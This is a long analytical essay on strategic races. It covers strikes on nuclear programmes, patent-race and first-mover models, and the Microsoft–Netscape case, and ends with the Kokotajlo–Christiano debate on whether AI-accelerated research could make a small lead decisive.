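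According to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), satellite images showed that the bombing had destroyed plants that prepare uranium for enrichment. The images also showed damage to the three main enrichment facilities and to a factory that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage. But Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

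Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-backed body that inspects nuclear facilities, believed that most of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran would not let inspectors into the bombed sites to check. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the agency described regular activity at the bombed enrichment plants that it could not explain. Israel National News reported after the agency's November review that Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment site at Isfahan, but that inspectors did not know exactly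 where it was.

By early March the United States was attacking Iran again. It again gave the nuclear programme as a reason, which Jacobin's *The Iran War Will Probably Increase Nuclear Weapons Globally* (2026) calls a pretext. According to All Israel News, the IAEA still could not give the size or location of Iran's uranium stock in June 2026. Its inspectors had reportedly visited only one Iranian nuclear facility since the new war began, the power station at Bushehr.

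The 2025 attacks reduced what Iran could do and what outsiders knew about it. Inspectors had measured the stockpile until the bombing, but afterwards they had to guess its size. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this uncertainty makes another attack more likely, because a leader that cannot see what its rival is doing has to act on suspicion. The attacks may have succeeded if their aim was to delay an Iranian bomb, but they did not end the dispute, and the United States went back to war less than nine months after the first campaign ended.

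### How often, against whom, and with what result?

Including the Israeli attack on Iran, states have bombed nuclear programmes in peacetime only about three times in more than 80 years. Secret attacks are more common. A wider count in Lawfare, which also includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks, comes to 70 since 1942, and assassination is the most frequent method. Governments therefore try to slow rivals' programmes fairly often but seldom risk open war to do so.

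No state has bombed a great power's nuclear programme in peacetime. The main wartime case is Germany's programme, which depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, bombers set back production by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. Britain was already fighting an all-out war against Germany, so it had incurred the losses Powell calls *d*, and these attacks added very little to them.

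Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and there is no record of another state bombing any of their programmes before they succeeded. As of June 2026, none of the states whose programmes were bombed (Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran) was known to have built a bomb. Bombing may not explain this difference, because Germany also lost the war and Iraq had to accept inspectors after a defeat. Attackers also choose programmes they think they can stop, and both Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had concentrated their work in one main facility.

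Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Israel destroyed the reactor before it had begun to operate, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have tried again. Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks made between 1942 and 2007 and also found that the ones that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, and wartime attacks did worse because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where to find them. A state that attacks early, however, has the weakest legal case and the least evidence that the programme would ever have succeeded.

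## Do models of races predict that the leader pulls away?

If a rival gives up on its own, the leader doesn't have to attack it. Economists have studied when this happens mainly with models of patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets a patent that shuts the others out. Whether the leader pulls away depends on the model. In some models, the follower quits as soon as it is slightly behind. In others, it works less than the leader and falls further back, which economists call increasing dominance. There are also models in which the follower works harder than the leader and narrows the gap, which they call action-reaction.

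### Why a follower might quit at once

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a very small head start can be enough to make a rival drop out. In their simplest model, two companies can do research at only one speed, and one of them started earlier. Discovery is partly luck, but a company's chance of success grows with experience. One company alone could expect a profit, but both would expect a loss if they kept going until one of them succeeded. The follower drops out immediately, even if it started only a day late.

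This is surprising because a follower one day behind is almost as likely to win as the leader. But if both companies kept going, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from staying in, even against a rival that never quits. From then on the leader would certainly stay, and the follower, which could still expect only losses, would leave. Both companies can foresee this at the start, so the follower does not spend money on the race. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a follower will stay in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning.

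The result depends on the prize being too small for both companies to expect a profit from racing to the end. If both could, neither would have a reason to leave.

### A race of four steps

In another of their models, companies choose how fast to work, and a small version shows both outcomes. Suppose two companies are racing to make a discovery that takes four steps and is worth 100. In each round a company can quit, take one step at a cost of 10, or take two steps at a cost of 40. Taking two steps costs more per step, so a company without a rival would always take one step at a time. If both companies finish in the same round, the patent goes to whichever has done more research in total, and a coin toss decides a tie.

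The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The table shows how much each can expect to make from here, with the leader's figure first.

| | Follower quits | Follower hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Leader walks | 90, 0 | 40, 10 |
| Leader hurries | 60, 0 | 60, −40 |

If the leader can see what the follower is doing and respond in time, the follower quits. If the follower hurried, the leader would hurry too, because it would make 60 by hurrying and 40 by not hurrying. The follower would then lose the 40 it spent on hurrying. Once the follower quits, the leader can finish without hurrying and make 90.

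Now suppose each company learns what the other has done only after the round ends. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would walk, but then the follower could hurry, draw level and expect to make 10. If the follower were certain to hurry, the leader would hurry as well and the follower would lose 40. Neither can afford to be predictable, so both choose partly at random. The leader walks with a probability *p* that makes hurrying worth exactly nothing to the follower, and the follower quits with a probability *q* that makes the leader indifferent between its two speeds:

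$$50p - 40 = 0, \qquad 90q + 40(1-q) = 60$$

This gives *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. The follower hurries 60 per cent of the time, draws level in 48 per cent of races and wins 24 per cent of them. Because of the secrecy, the leader expects to make 60 instead of 90, but the follower still makes nothing on average. The companies spend the missing 30 on research that neither would have paid for if the leader could have watched its rival.

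A follower with three steps left quits in either case, because it cannot finish this round even if it hurries, and the leader can. Fudenberg and colleagues find that in longer races, too, a follower two or more steps behind drops out, however valuable the prize. In closer races, a bigger prize makes level companies fight hard for longer. It also makes a follower one step behind willing to compete when further from the finish, and makes both that follower and the leader more likely to hurry. In the model, two companies that start level go through a burst of expensive research, then one gets ahead and the other leaves. As the delay before each company learns of the other's progress approaches zero, even a follower one step behind gives up, as in the simplest model.

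The two-step rule is too strict for most real races because it assumes that every step succeeds. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a race in which a company must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design, and both stages depend on luck. A lagging company may happen to make the preliminary invention first and so leapfrog, or overtake, the leader, which may then quit. Depending on the costs, the follower may leave at the start, stay to the end, or leave if it hasn't succeeded by a certain date.

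One side in a race may keep its secrets better than the other. During the American atomic monopoly, Soviet spies reported on the US programme, while the CIA's estimate of Soviet progress was off by about four years. In the four-step race, a leader in that position would walk when it should have hurried. In the 1983 model, rivals learn everything one round late. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) takes secrecy further by letting each competitor's private information change as the race goes on.

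### Why a leader might work harder

Few real followers quit the moment they fall behind, so researchers later modeled how much each side invests. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and where it starts.

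In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), technical progress is uncertain, and the follower no longer has to give up. The leader still makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a race with two stages. Both models predict increasing dominance, since a leader that works harder than the follower will tend to get further ahead.

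One reason the leader works harder is that success is worth more near the end. A company on the last stage gets the whole prize if it succeeds, while a company on the first stage gets only the right to attempt the last. Rasmusen (1989) gives another reason in *A Theory of Rivalry*, an unpublished draft. Rivals work hardest when they are level, so the leader can avoid some effort by staying ahead. Suppose that being ahead is worth 10 more than being level, and being level is worth 10 more than being behind, but that level rivals each have to put in extra effort equivalent to a loss of 3. A follower that draws level gains 10 but loses 3 to the extra effort, a net gain of 7. A leader that is caught loses 10 plus the same 3, a total of 13, so it has nearly twice as much reason to make an effort. This difference disappears in the last round of Rasmusen's model, because there are no later rounds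 in which to save effort.

### Why a follower might work harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that these models make past research count for too little. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a company that has spent five years on a stage is no closer to completing it than one that began yesterday. Only finishing the stage counts. Doraszelski instead gives each company a stock of knowledge *z*, which grows with its current effort *u* and fades if the company neglects it. The company's chance of making the discovery at any moment, given that nobody has made it yet, is

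$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

The numbers *λ* and *γ* set how much current effort and old knowledge contribute, respectively. Each addition to the stock of knowledge helps equally if *ψ* is 1, and helps more than the one before if *ψ* is 2.

In this model the leader can put in less effort, because the knowledge it already has will keep giving it a chance of success. It also has less to gain from winning now. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader's position is worth 70 because it will probably win anyway, and the follower's is worth 20. Winning now would gain the leader 30 and the follower 80.

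The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them by computer for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and set aside a few per cent where the calculation was unreliable. Whenever *ψ* was 1, the follower spent more than the leader. When *ψ* was 2, the follower spent more from every starting position in only 13 per cent of cases. In the others, a follower with very little knowledge could be discouraged at first and start to chase the leader only once it had built up more. The gap still narrowed from every starting position in 68 per cent of the cases where *ψ* was 2. It can narrow even when the follower spends less, because knowledge fades and the leader has more of it to lose.

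A follower that narrows the gap may still lose. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both companies eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout, but its chance of winning is only 14 per cent if the race ends almost immediately and 28 per cent over the whole race. The leader remains the clear favourite, so it can sensibly ease off.

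The assumption that most changes the prediction is that the formula adds effort and knowledge, so old knowledge can produce the discovery even if everyone stops working. This is realistic for a laboratory waiting for results from experiments it has already started, an interpretation Doraszelski gives. But in much engineering, old knowledge is useful only to people who are still working. If the formula multiplied effort by knowledge, a leader with three times the follower's knowledge would get three times as much from each extra hour of research and have more reason to keep going. Doraszelski acknowledges that this would push the result back towards increasing dominance.

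### Do lagging companies speed up?

The limited evidence mostly suggests that companies that fall behind try to catch up. Doraszelski cites a 1997 study of disk drive makers by Josh Lerner, in which those behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. Tarun Khanna found in 1995 that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier. An older study of the chemical industry, by Henry Grabowski and Nevins Baxter, found that companies raised their research spending when their rivals did. This shows that companies respond to each other, but not that those behind respond more.

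In *Technological Races in Global Industries*, Gottinger (2001) describes a "robust tendency" for firms that fall behind to speed up, but acknowledges that very few empirical studies existed. Some followers want only to stay close to the leader, which costs less than overtaking it. A company with a protected home market may be content with this for years. Japan's computer makers caught up with the world's leading firms only gradually. Gottinger thinks companies will try to overtake the leader more often when being first is far more profitable than being a close second, though a follower may still find the attempt too expensive.

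These studies are all more than 20 years old, and they cover industries that sold one improved product after another. A company that lost the race for this year's disk drive could still sell next year's, so it had much less reason to give up than the follower in a race for a single patent. The evidence may also miss companies that did give up. If six of ten trailing companies leave the industry and the other four work harder, a study of the companies that stayed will find that followers speed up.

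Doraszelski's own anecdotes are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2000 Intel promised to match a low-power chip from Transmeta, a small company. Intel was behind in one feature but was by far the larger company, so its response is little evidence of how weak followers behave. His other example is the race to read the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had been running for eight years when Celera Genomics entered in 1998. The project then brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. The two announced their drafts together in June 2000, although Doraszelski says that Celera's came first. The race is still a good example of leapfrogging, because Celera used a faster method and made up most of an eight-year gap in two years. But Celera could also use the project's published data, so the leader was helping its rival to catch up.

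### Races between states

A state has more reason than a company to continue after it has lost the race to be first. A company that leaves a patent race can put its money into something else, but a state cannot move away from a dangerous neighbour. Coming second is also worth more to a state, because a second country with the atomic bomb can deter the first, while a second patent on the same invention is worthless.

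*Military Technology Races* (1999), by the political scientist Vally Koubi, adapts the two-stage patent race to this situation. Her model predicts that the laggard will spend more after its rival makes a breakthrough, provided that the rival cannot use the breakthrough to attack before the laggard catches up. The breakthrough puts the laggard at a disadvantage that will last until it has the technology too, and escaping that disadvantage is a stronger reason to spend than the chance of gaining an advantage was.

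Several Cold War cases fit. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States founded NASA, and by the mid-1960s the agency received more than 4 per cent of federal spending. The Soviet crash programme to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima also fits, although Stalin could not rule out an American attack. Fear of attack may even make a laggard hurry more, as long as it expects to finish in time. Stealth aircraft fit less well, because the Soviet Union spent its money on air defence instead of building its own. A state that falls behind can look for a way to counter the new weapon, whereas the follower in a patent race can usually aim only for the patent.

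Koubi's condition also connects these models to Powell's, because a laggard that speeds up makes the balance of power shift faster, and a fast shift gives a leader a reason to attack. Her prediction is therefore most likely to hold where an attack would be hopeless or ruinous for the leader.

Leaders may also choose to go slowly. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, 2012) models a leader whose rivals learn from the weapons it introduces. Such a leader may do better to release its innovations gradually than all at once. Suppose it has four improvements ready and its rival can copy anything two years after seeing it. If the leader introduces all four together, it is four improvements ahead for two years and then has no lead. If it introduces one every two years, it is one ahead for eight years.

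Whether the leader should release its improvements slowly or all at once depends on what it wants the advantage for. If being one improvement ahead is enough to deter the rival, releasing them slowly gives eight years of safety. If the leader wants to win a war and needs to be three improvements ahead to do it, it has a chance only if it releases them all at once, though its lead won't last as long.

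Blanken and Lepore's historical case is the British navy, which was cautious for much of the nineteenth century. In 1858 its chief designer, Baldwin Walker, advised that a country with so many ships had no interest in introducing an expensive new type until a foreign power forced it to. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched the larger and faster *Warrior* a year later. Britain was letting others go first and relying on its shipyards to overtake them. This differs from releasing its own inventions slowly, but both policies protect the value of an existing fleet. Britain abandoned its caution with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, once holding back would no longer have kept other navies behind.

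Blanken (2017), in *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*, applies the argument to the United States. He thinks the country could prevent the rise of dangerous rivals by slowing the release of new military technology. This would work best against a rival that learns mainly by copying American weapons. A rival with its own strong laboratories would keep developing new technology, and the United States might not discover this until it had lost the lead.

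| Assumption | Effect on the leader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The follower cannot overtake, and the prize is too small for two | Rival quits; leader can slow down | The four-step race when the leader can watch its rival |
| The follower can hide its progress | Must hurry or risk being caught | The Soviet bomb of 1949 |
| Luck or a new method can skip ahead | May lose the lead suddenly | Celera and the human genome |
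| Success is worth more near the finish | Works harder and tends to pull away | Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race |
| Old knowledge keeps paying off without new effort | Eases off; the gap narrows, but it usually still wins | Doraszelski's model when *ψ* is 1 |
| The winner cannot attack before the loser catches up | Faces a rival that spends more | The United States after the first Soviet satellite |
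| Rivals learn mainly from what the leader releases | Can make its lead last by releasing improvements slowly | Four improvements introduced over eight years |

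## Do the first companies in a market keep rivals out?

The winner of a patent race can use the law to shut out its rivals. Most companies that open a new market have weaker protection or none, but until the early 1990s the evidence suggested that many of them kept their lead anyway. Researchers relied mainly on PIMS, a database in which companies reported on their own businesses. In that database, market pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, had an average market share of 29 per cent, and almost half of them led their markets. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* found that 19 of the brands that had led 25 product categories in 1923 were still in first place.

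### The pioneers that nobody counted

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that PIMS covered only businesses that still existed, so it left out pioneers that had failed. One employee at each business decided whether it had been a pioneer, sometimes decades after the event. The database also defined a pioneer loosely, as "one of the pioneers", and 52 per cent of businesses said they were one, including several competitors in the same market.

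Golder and Tellis instead read what reporters and other observers had written while each market was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Old sources can differ greatly from what people remember. In 1965, for example, *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

They defined a product's pioneer as the first company to sell it, and counted a pioneer as failed once sales under its original brand name ended. In 14 categories, such as soap and tea, the product was too old for them to identify the pioneer, so their main results come from the other 36.

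| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders were the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and a light beer called Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite.

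Failed pioneers have a market share of zero, so leaving them out raises the pioneers' average share from 10 per cent to 19, which explains nearly half the difference from PIMS. Golder and Tellis think the rest is probably due to companies that arrived later, succeeded and came to regard themselves as pioneers. The same counting problem makes conquests look common in military history, but it is worse here because the record omits the leaders that failed and also lists their successors as having been first.

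The comparison with early leaders favours those companies, because Golder and Tellis selected them for their success. A company deciding whether to wait cannot choose to become one. It would be fairer to compare pioneers with all later entrants. The study covered about ten brands per category, so a brand picked at random had roughly a 10 per cent chance of leading its market, almost the same as the pioneers' 11 per cent. On these rough figures, going first made little difference to a company's chance of leading.

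If anything, the choice of categories favoured pioneers. Golder and Tellis took 12 of the 36 categories from the *Advertising Age* list of long-lasting leaders and chose seven more because each had a famous pioneer. They also left out pioneers of types of product that never found a lasting market.

The results depend on how markets are defined. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox was the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis put Xerox in a wider market for copying machines, which 3M had entered nine years earlier, and defend broad categories on the ground that any leader is the pioneer of something if the category is narrow enough. But counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers still leading only from four to five out of 36.

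Market share is also a poor measure of whether pioneering pays. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. That study used PIMS too, so it probably overstates how well pioneers did. But a company can make a good return before it fails, and many start-ups hope to be bought by a larger company. Lieberman says in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

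### How a lead can shut others out

Some leaders keep rivals out for a long time. Lieberman and Montgomery think people should be suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that does not explain how the advantage works.

A leader might keep rivals out by getting better with practice. Suppose a company's cost per unit falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. A leader that has made 400 units will have a cost 36 per cent below that of a follower that has made 100. If each then makes 100 a year, after nine years the leader will have made 1,300 and the follower 1,000, and the leader's cost will be only 8 per cent lower. A head start in experience therefore fades unless the leader keeps selling much more than its rival. Followers also learn from leaders. Lieberman found in 1989 that latecomers had entered 39 chemical industries despite strong learning effects, because knowledge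 of the production methods had spread.

A leader may also control something its rivals need. The company that became Alcoa began making aluminium in 1888 and remained the only American producer of the raw metal until the Second World War, three decades after its main patents expired. It bought up good deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and some of its contracts barred power companies from supplying other aluminium makers. Very few pioneers have done as well as Alcoa, which was also helped by a tariff on imports.

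Patents gave Xerox a similar position in plain-paper copying, where it had almost no competition from 1959 until IBM entered in 1970. In most industries, patents protect much less. Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators had duplicated 60 per cent of patented innovations within four years, spending about 65 per cent as much as the pioneers had.

Customers may stay with a leader because switching is hard. A business that has trained its staff on one product would have to retrain them to use another, and airlines use frequent-flyer programmes to discourage customers from switching. The difficulty of switching gives the leader little advantage with people who have never bought the product, so a fast-growing market still has plenty of room for newcomers.

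Products with network effects, such as telephones, become more useful as more people use them. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can drive a competitor out. In Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, in equal numbers, but all of them also get more from a technology that has more users. If one technology gets far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it. Call the lead at which this happens *K*. It depends on how much better people like their favourite and how much each additional user adds:

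$$K = \frac{\text{extra value of the favourite}}{\text{value added by each user}}$$

If the two groups feel equally strongly and A is now *d* users ahead, its chance of taking the market is

$$P = \frac{K+d}{2K}$$

If *K* is 10, a lead of two users gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of eight gives it 90 per cent. Once the lead reaches ten, every later user chooses A. A small early lead therefore helps but is far from decisive. The winner may also be the worse technology, and a small subsidy to the loser will not bring it back into use.

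Nobody in this model owns either technology or tries to exclude anyone. Buyers shut B out by each choosing the technology that suits them, so a leader with a strong network effect can end a race without intending to. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefit of having more users levels off.

Strong network effects do not reliably protect the company that entered first. Lieberman and Montgomery report a 2004 study of 45 products in which strong network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, though they helped large pioneers and those with radically new products. A 2010 study found that network effects helped pioneers when new versions of a product worked with old ones but competing brands did not work with each other, and hurt pioneers when competing brands worked with each other but new versions did not work with old ones.

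A leader can also exclude rivals deliberately. For example, it can tie products, which means making customers who want one product take another as well, or it can buy a rival and close it. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied drug companies and estimated in 2021 that in between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample, the buyer ended work on a drug that would have competed with its own. This is the closest commercial equivalent of destroying a rival before it catches up, but the rival's owners usually agree to the sale and get paid.

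### Why followers catch up

Followers save money because the pioneer has already taught customers what the product is for and discovered which designs do not work. A follower that enters just as the industry settles on a standard design avoids most of the expensive mistakes. It can also aim at a better part of the market, as Nestlé did when its Taster's Choice overtook Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee on the market. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) give this example in *Late Mover Advantage* and add that latecomers can also win by innovating.

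Followers get their best opportunities when technology changes. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compared 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. A 2016 study of European mobile phone companies, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Established companies are also slow to sell a product that will take customers from their existing one. The British navy similarly worried about making its old battleships obsolete.

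Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast the technology and the market change. An article on the business site Zawya (2005) describes the four combinations of fast and slow change. A pioneer does best when both change slowly. Fewer than 5 per cent of households had bought a vacuum cleaner by 1930, for example, so Hoover, founded in 1908, had decades to build its position. If the market grows quickly but the technology is stable, a pioneer needs the money and factories to keep up with demand. If the technology changes quickly but few people are buying, a pioneer faces years of losses while newcomers improve on its product. When both change quickly, a pioneer is very vulnerable.

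The theory is plausible, but some of the article's examples are wrong. The article calls Sony the first mover in personal stereos and Gillette the first in safety razors. Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic sold a personal stereo nine years before Sony's Walkman, and that a company called Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette.

Skill matters as well as timing. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that pioneers with weak technology were less likely to survive than companies that waited. This makes it hard to tell whether a successful pioneer won because it was early or because its technology was good.

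### Microsoft and Netscape

By the mid-1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. It had more than 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on computers with Intel-compatible chips, according to LexPlug's summary of the later court case, *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and more people then bought it because most programs ran on it.

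Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994 and soon had most of the market. Navigator ran on several operating systems, and so did programs written in Java, a language from Sun Microsystems. If developers began to write for Navigator and Java instead of Windows, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Sun understood this. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun's chief technology officer, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

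Microsoft acted against Netscape's browser, Navigator, and the Java programming language long before either could replace Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Microsoft first sought an agreement with Netscape and then denied Netscape the most important ways of reaching customers. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and gave it away. Its licences stopped computer makers from removing Explorer. It gave AOL, the largest internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL agreed to supply Navigator to very few of its subscribers. It got Apple to make Explorer its default browser by threatening to stop developing the Mac version of Office. It also misled Java developers into writing programs that would run only on Windows.

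Netscape Navigator's share of browser use fell from about 80 per cent in early 1996 to around half in 1998. AOL bought Netscape in 1999, and by the early 2000s more than 90 per cent of web users used Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In 2000 a trial judge ruled against the company and ordered it to split in two. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld the main charge, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It overturned the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market and told a lower court to reconsider whether tying Microsoft's browser, Explorer, to Windows was illegal. It also cancelled the break-up, partly because the trial judge had given secret interviews to journalists. The appeal judges held that the law protects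 even rivals that are not yet direct competitors, but they did not object to Microsoft giving Explorer away. Under a later settlement, Microsoft had to let computer makers promote other browsers and had to disclose the technical information rivals needed to make their software work with Windows.

Microsoft had beaten Netscape by the time the appeal judges ruled. They remarked that six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". But the victory did not give Microsoft lasting control of the browser market. Netscape had published Navigator's source code in 1998, and the project that grew out of it released the Firefox browser in 2004. Google released Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer about four years later.

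Windows gave Microsoft little help in search, because people could open Google in any browser and Google did not need Windows developers to write anything for it. Microsoft also did not launch a search engine based on its own technology until 2005. In phones, Microsoft had been selling software for years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007. But Windows programs would not run on a phone, so the many programs that protected Microsoft on computers did not help it there. Google also let phone makers use its Android system free, while Microsoft charged them. By the time Microsoft released a modern replacement for its phone software in 2010, developers were already writing for Apple and Google, and this network effect kept Microsoft out of phones as it had kept others out of personal computers.

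Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the antitrust case had distracted the company and that it would otherwise have won in phones. He had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. But the case may well have mattered in search. If Microsoft had not feared the courts, it could have used Internet Explorer to steer people away from Google, though nobody can test how far it would have gone.

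### Law and the five conditions

A company usually has less time to exclude its rivals than it once did. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Entering a market is much easier than catching up with its leader, so these figures understate how long leads last. The leader may also have to win before the courts respond. Microsoft took most of Netscape's market in about three years, and the courts took longer than that to stop it.

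A company can act against its rivals mostly through money, contracts and the law. Patents and exclusive contracts are worth little unless courts enforce them. No company can lawfully destroy a competitor's laboratory. The engineers of a defeated company can therefore take what they know to another employer, whereas the losers of a war may be killed or captured.

A company's most dangerous rivals often come from another industry, where it has little power to shut them out. Microsoft's contracts with computer makers worked well against other browsers but gave it no control over Apple's phones. Governments are even harder to defeat, as Microsoft found despite having its software on most of the world's personal computers.

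Companies are much more willing than states to shut out their rivals. Truman regarded preventive war as wrong, but most managers see taking all of a rival's customers as ordinary business. They hold back mainly because they fear lawsuits or because exclusion would cost more than it earned. Companies are therefore better evidence than states of what leaders can do when they want to win outright. Even so, most of the pioneers Golder and Tellis studied lost their lead.

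The law also limits how long a company can keep its rivals out. In 1945 an American court ruled that Alcoa had an illegal monopoly, and the government sold two competitors aluminium plants it had built during the war. In 1975 Xerox settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to license its patents, and Japanese manufacturers soon took much of its market. Governments don't always promote competition, since they also grant monopolies and approve most mergers. But unlike a company, a state that wins a technological race has no court above it that can make it share the technology.

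## Does faster progress turn a small lead into a large one?

Most past technological leaders did not have time to shut out their strongest rivals. The main reason to expect AI to be different is that it could speed up progress. If AI systems take over much of the work of research, technology might advance as far in one year as it used to in ten, and a leader one year ahead might have an advantage that once took a decade to build. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019 but later withdrew it after realising that he had confused how much more the leader knows with how long its rivals need to catch up.

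### Kokotajlo's argument

In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and asked how far ahead a country would have needed to be in the past to defeat everyone else. He measured leads with the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier, for example Germany in 1939 fighting the world of 1910.

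If a 30-year lead was once enough, progress ten times faster would reduce the necessary lead to three years, and progress 100 times faster would reduce it to less than four months. Leads of that length are common in technology.

The 30-year figure is a guess about wars that never happened. Germany in 1939 relied on imported fuel and materials that the world produced in much smaller quantities in 1910, so against that earlier world its tanks might have stopped before it conquered much. The figure is also about great powers, which are far larger than an AI project. In 2019, an AI project that spent a billion dollars a year made up roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have had to double about 17 times to match the rest of it.

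Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that, contrary to a common objection, a project could get far ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them secret. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, and the leader makes 30 and hides them all. The leader produces only 3 per cent of the total but can use all 1,030.

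The leader would have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because spies and the organisations they infiltrate would still be human. He also thought a project could survive for years without selling its discoveries, as DeepMind had while costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

In his scenario the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give only 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is far short of the 30 he thought necessary.

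### Christiano's replies

Christiano objected that a company that keeps its technology secret gives up money that others would pay to use it, which it could spend on more research. If AI became extremely valuable, the companies that sold it would grow much faster than one that kept it to itself. A rich backer could support the secretive company, but not for long in a booming economy. If the economy doubled every year and the backer's fortune stayed the same, the share of the world's computers that the fortune could buy would fall to an eighth of its original size after three years.

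Much of the disagreement stemmed from different views of what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo thought it came mainly from a few exceptional people exchanging ideas, which a company can keep secret. Christiano put more weight on computing power, energy and data, all of which cost money. But a company can keep its methods secret and still earn money. Google earns money from its search engine without revealing how it ranks pages, and an AI company can sell the use of a model without publishing how the model was made. A government could also tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

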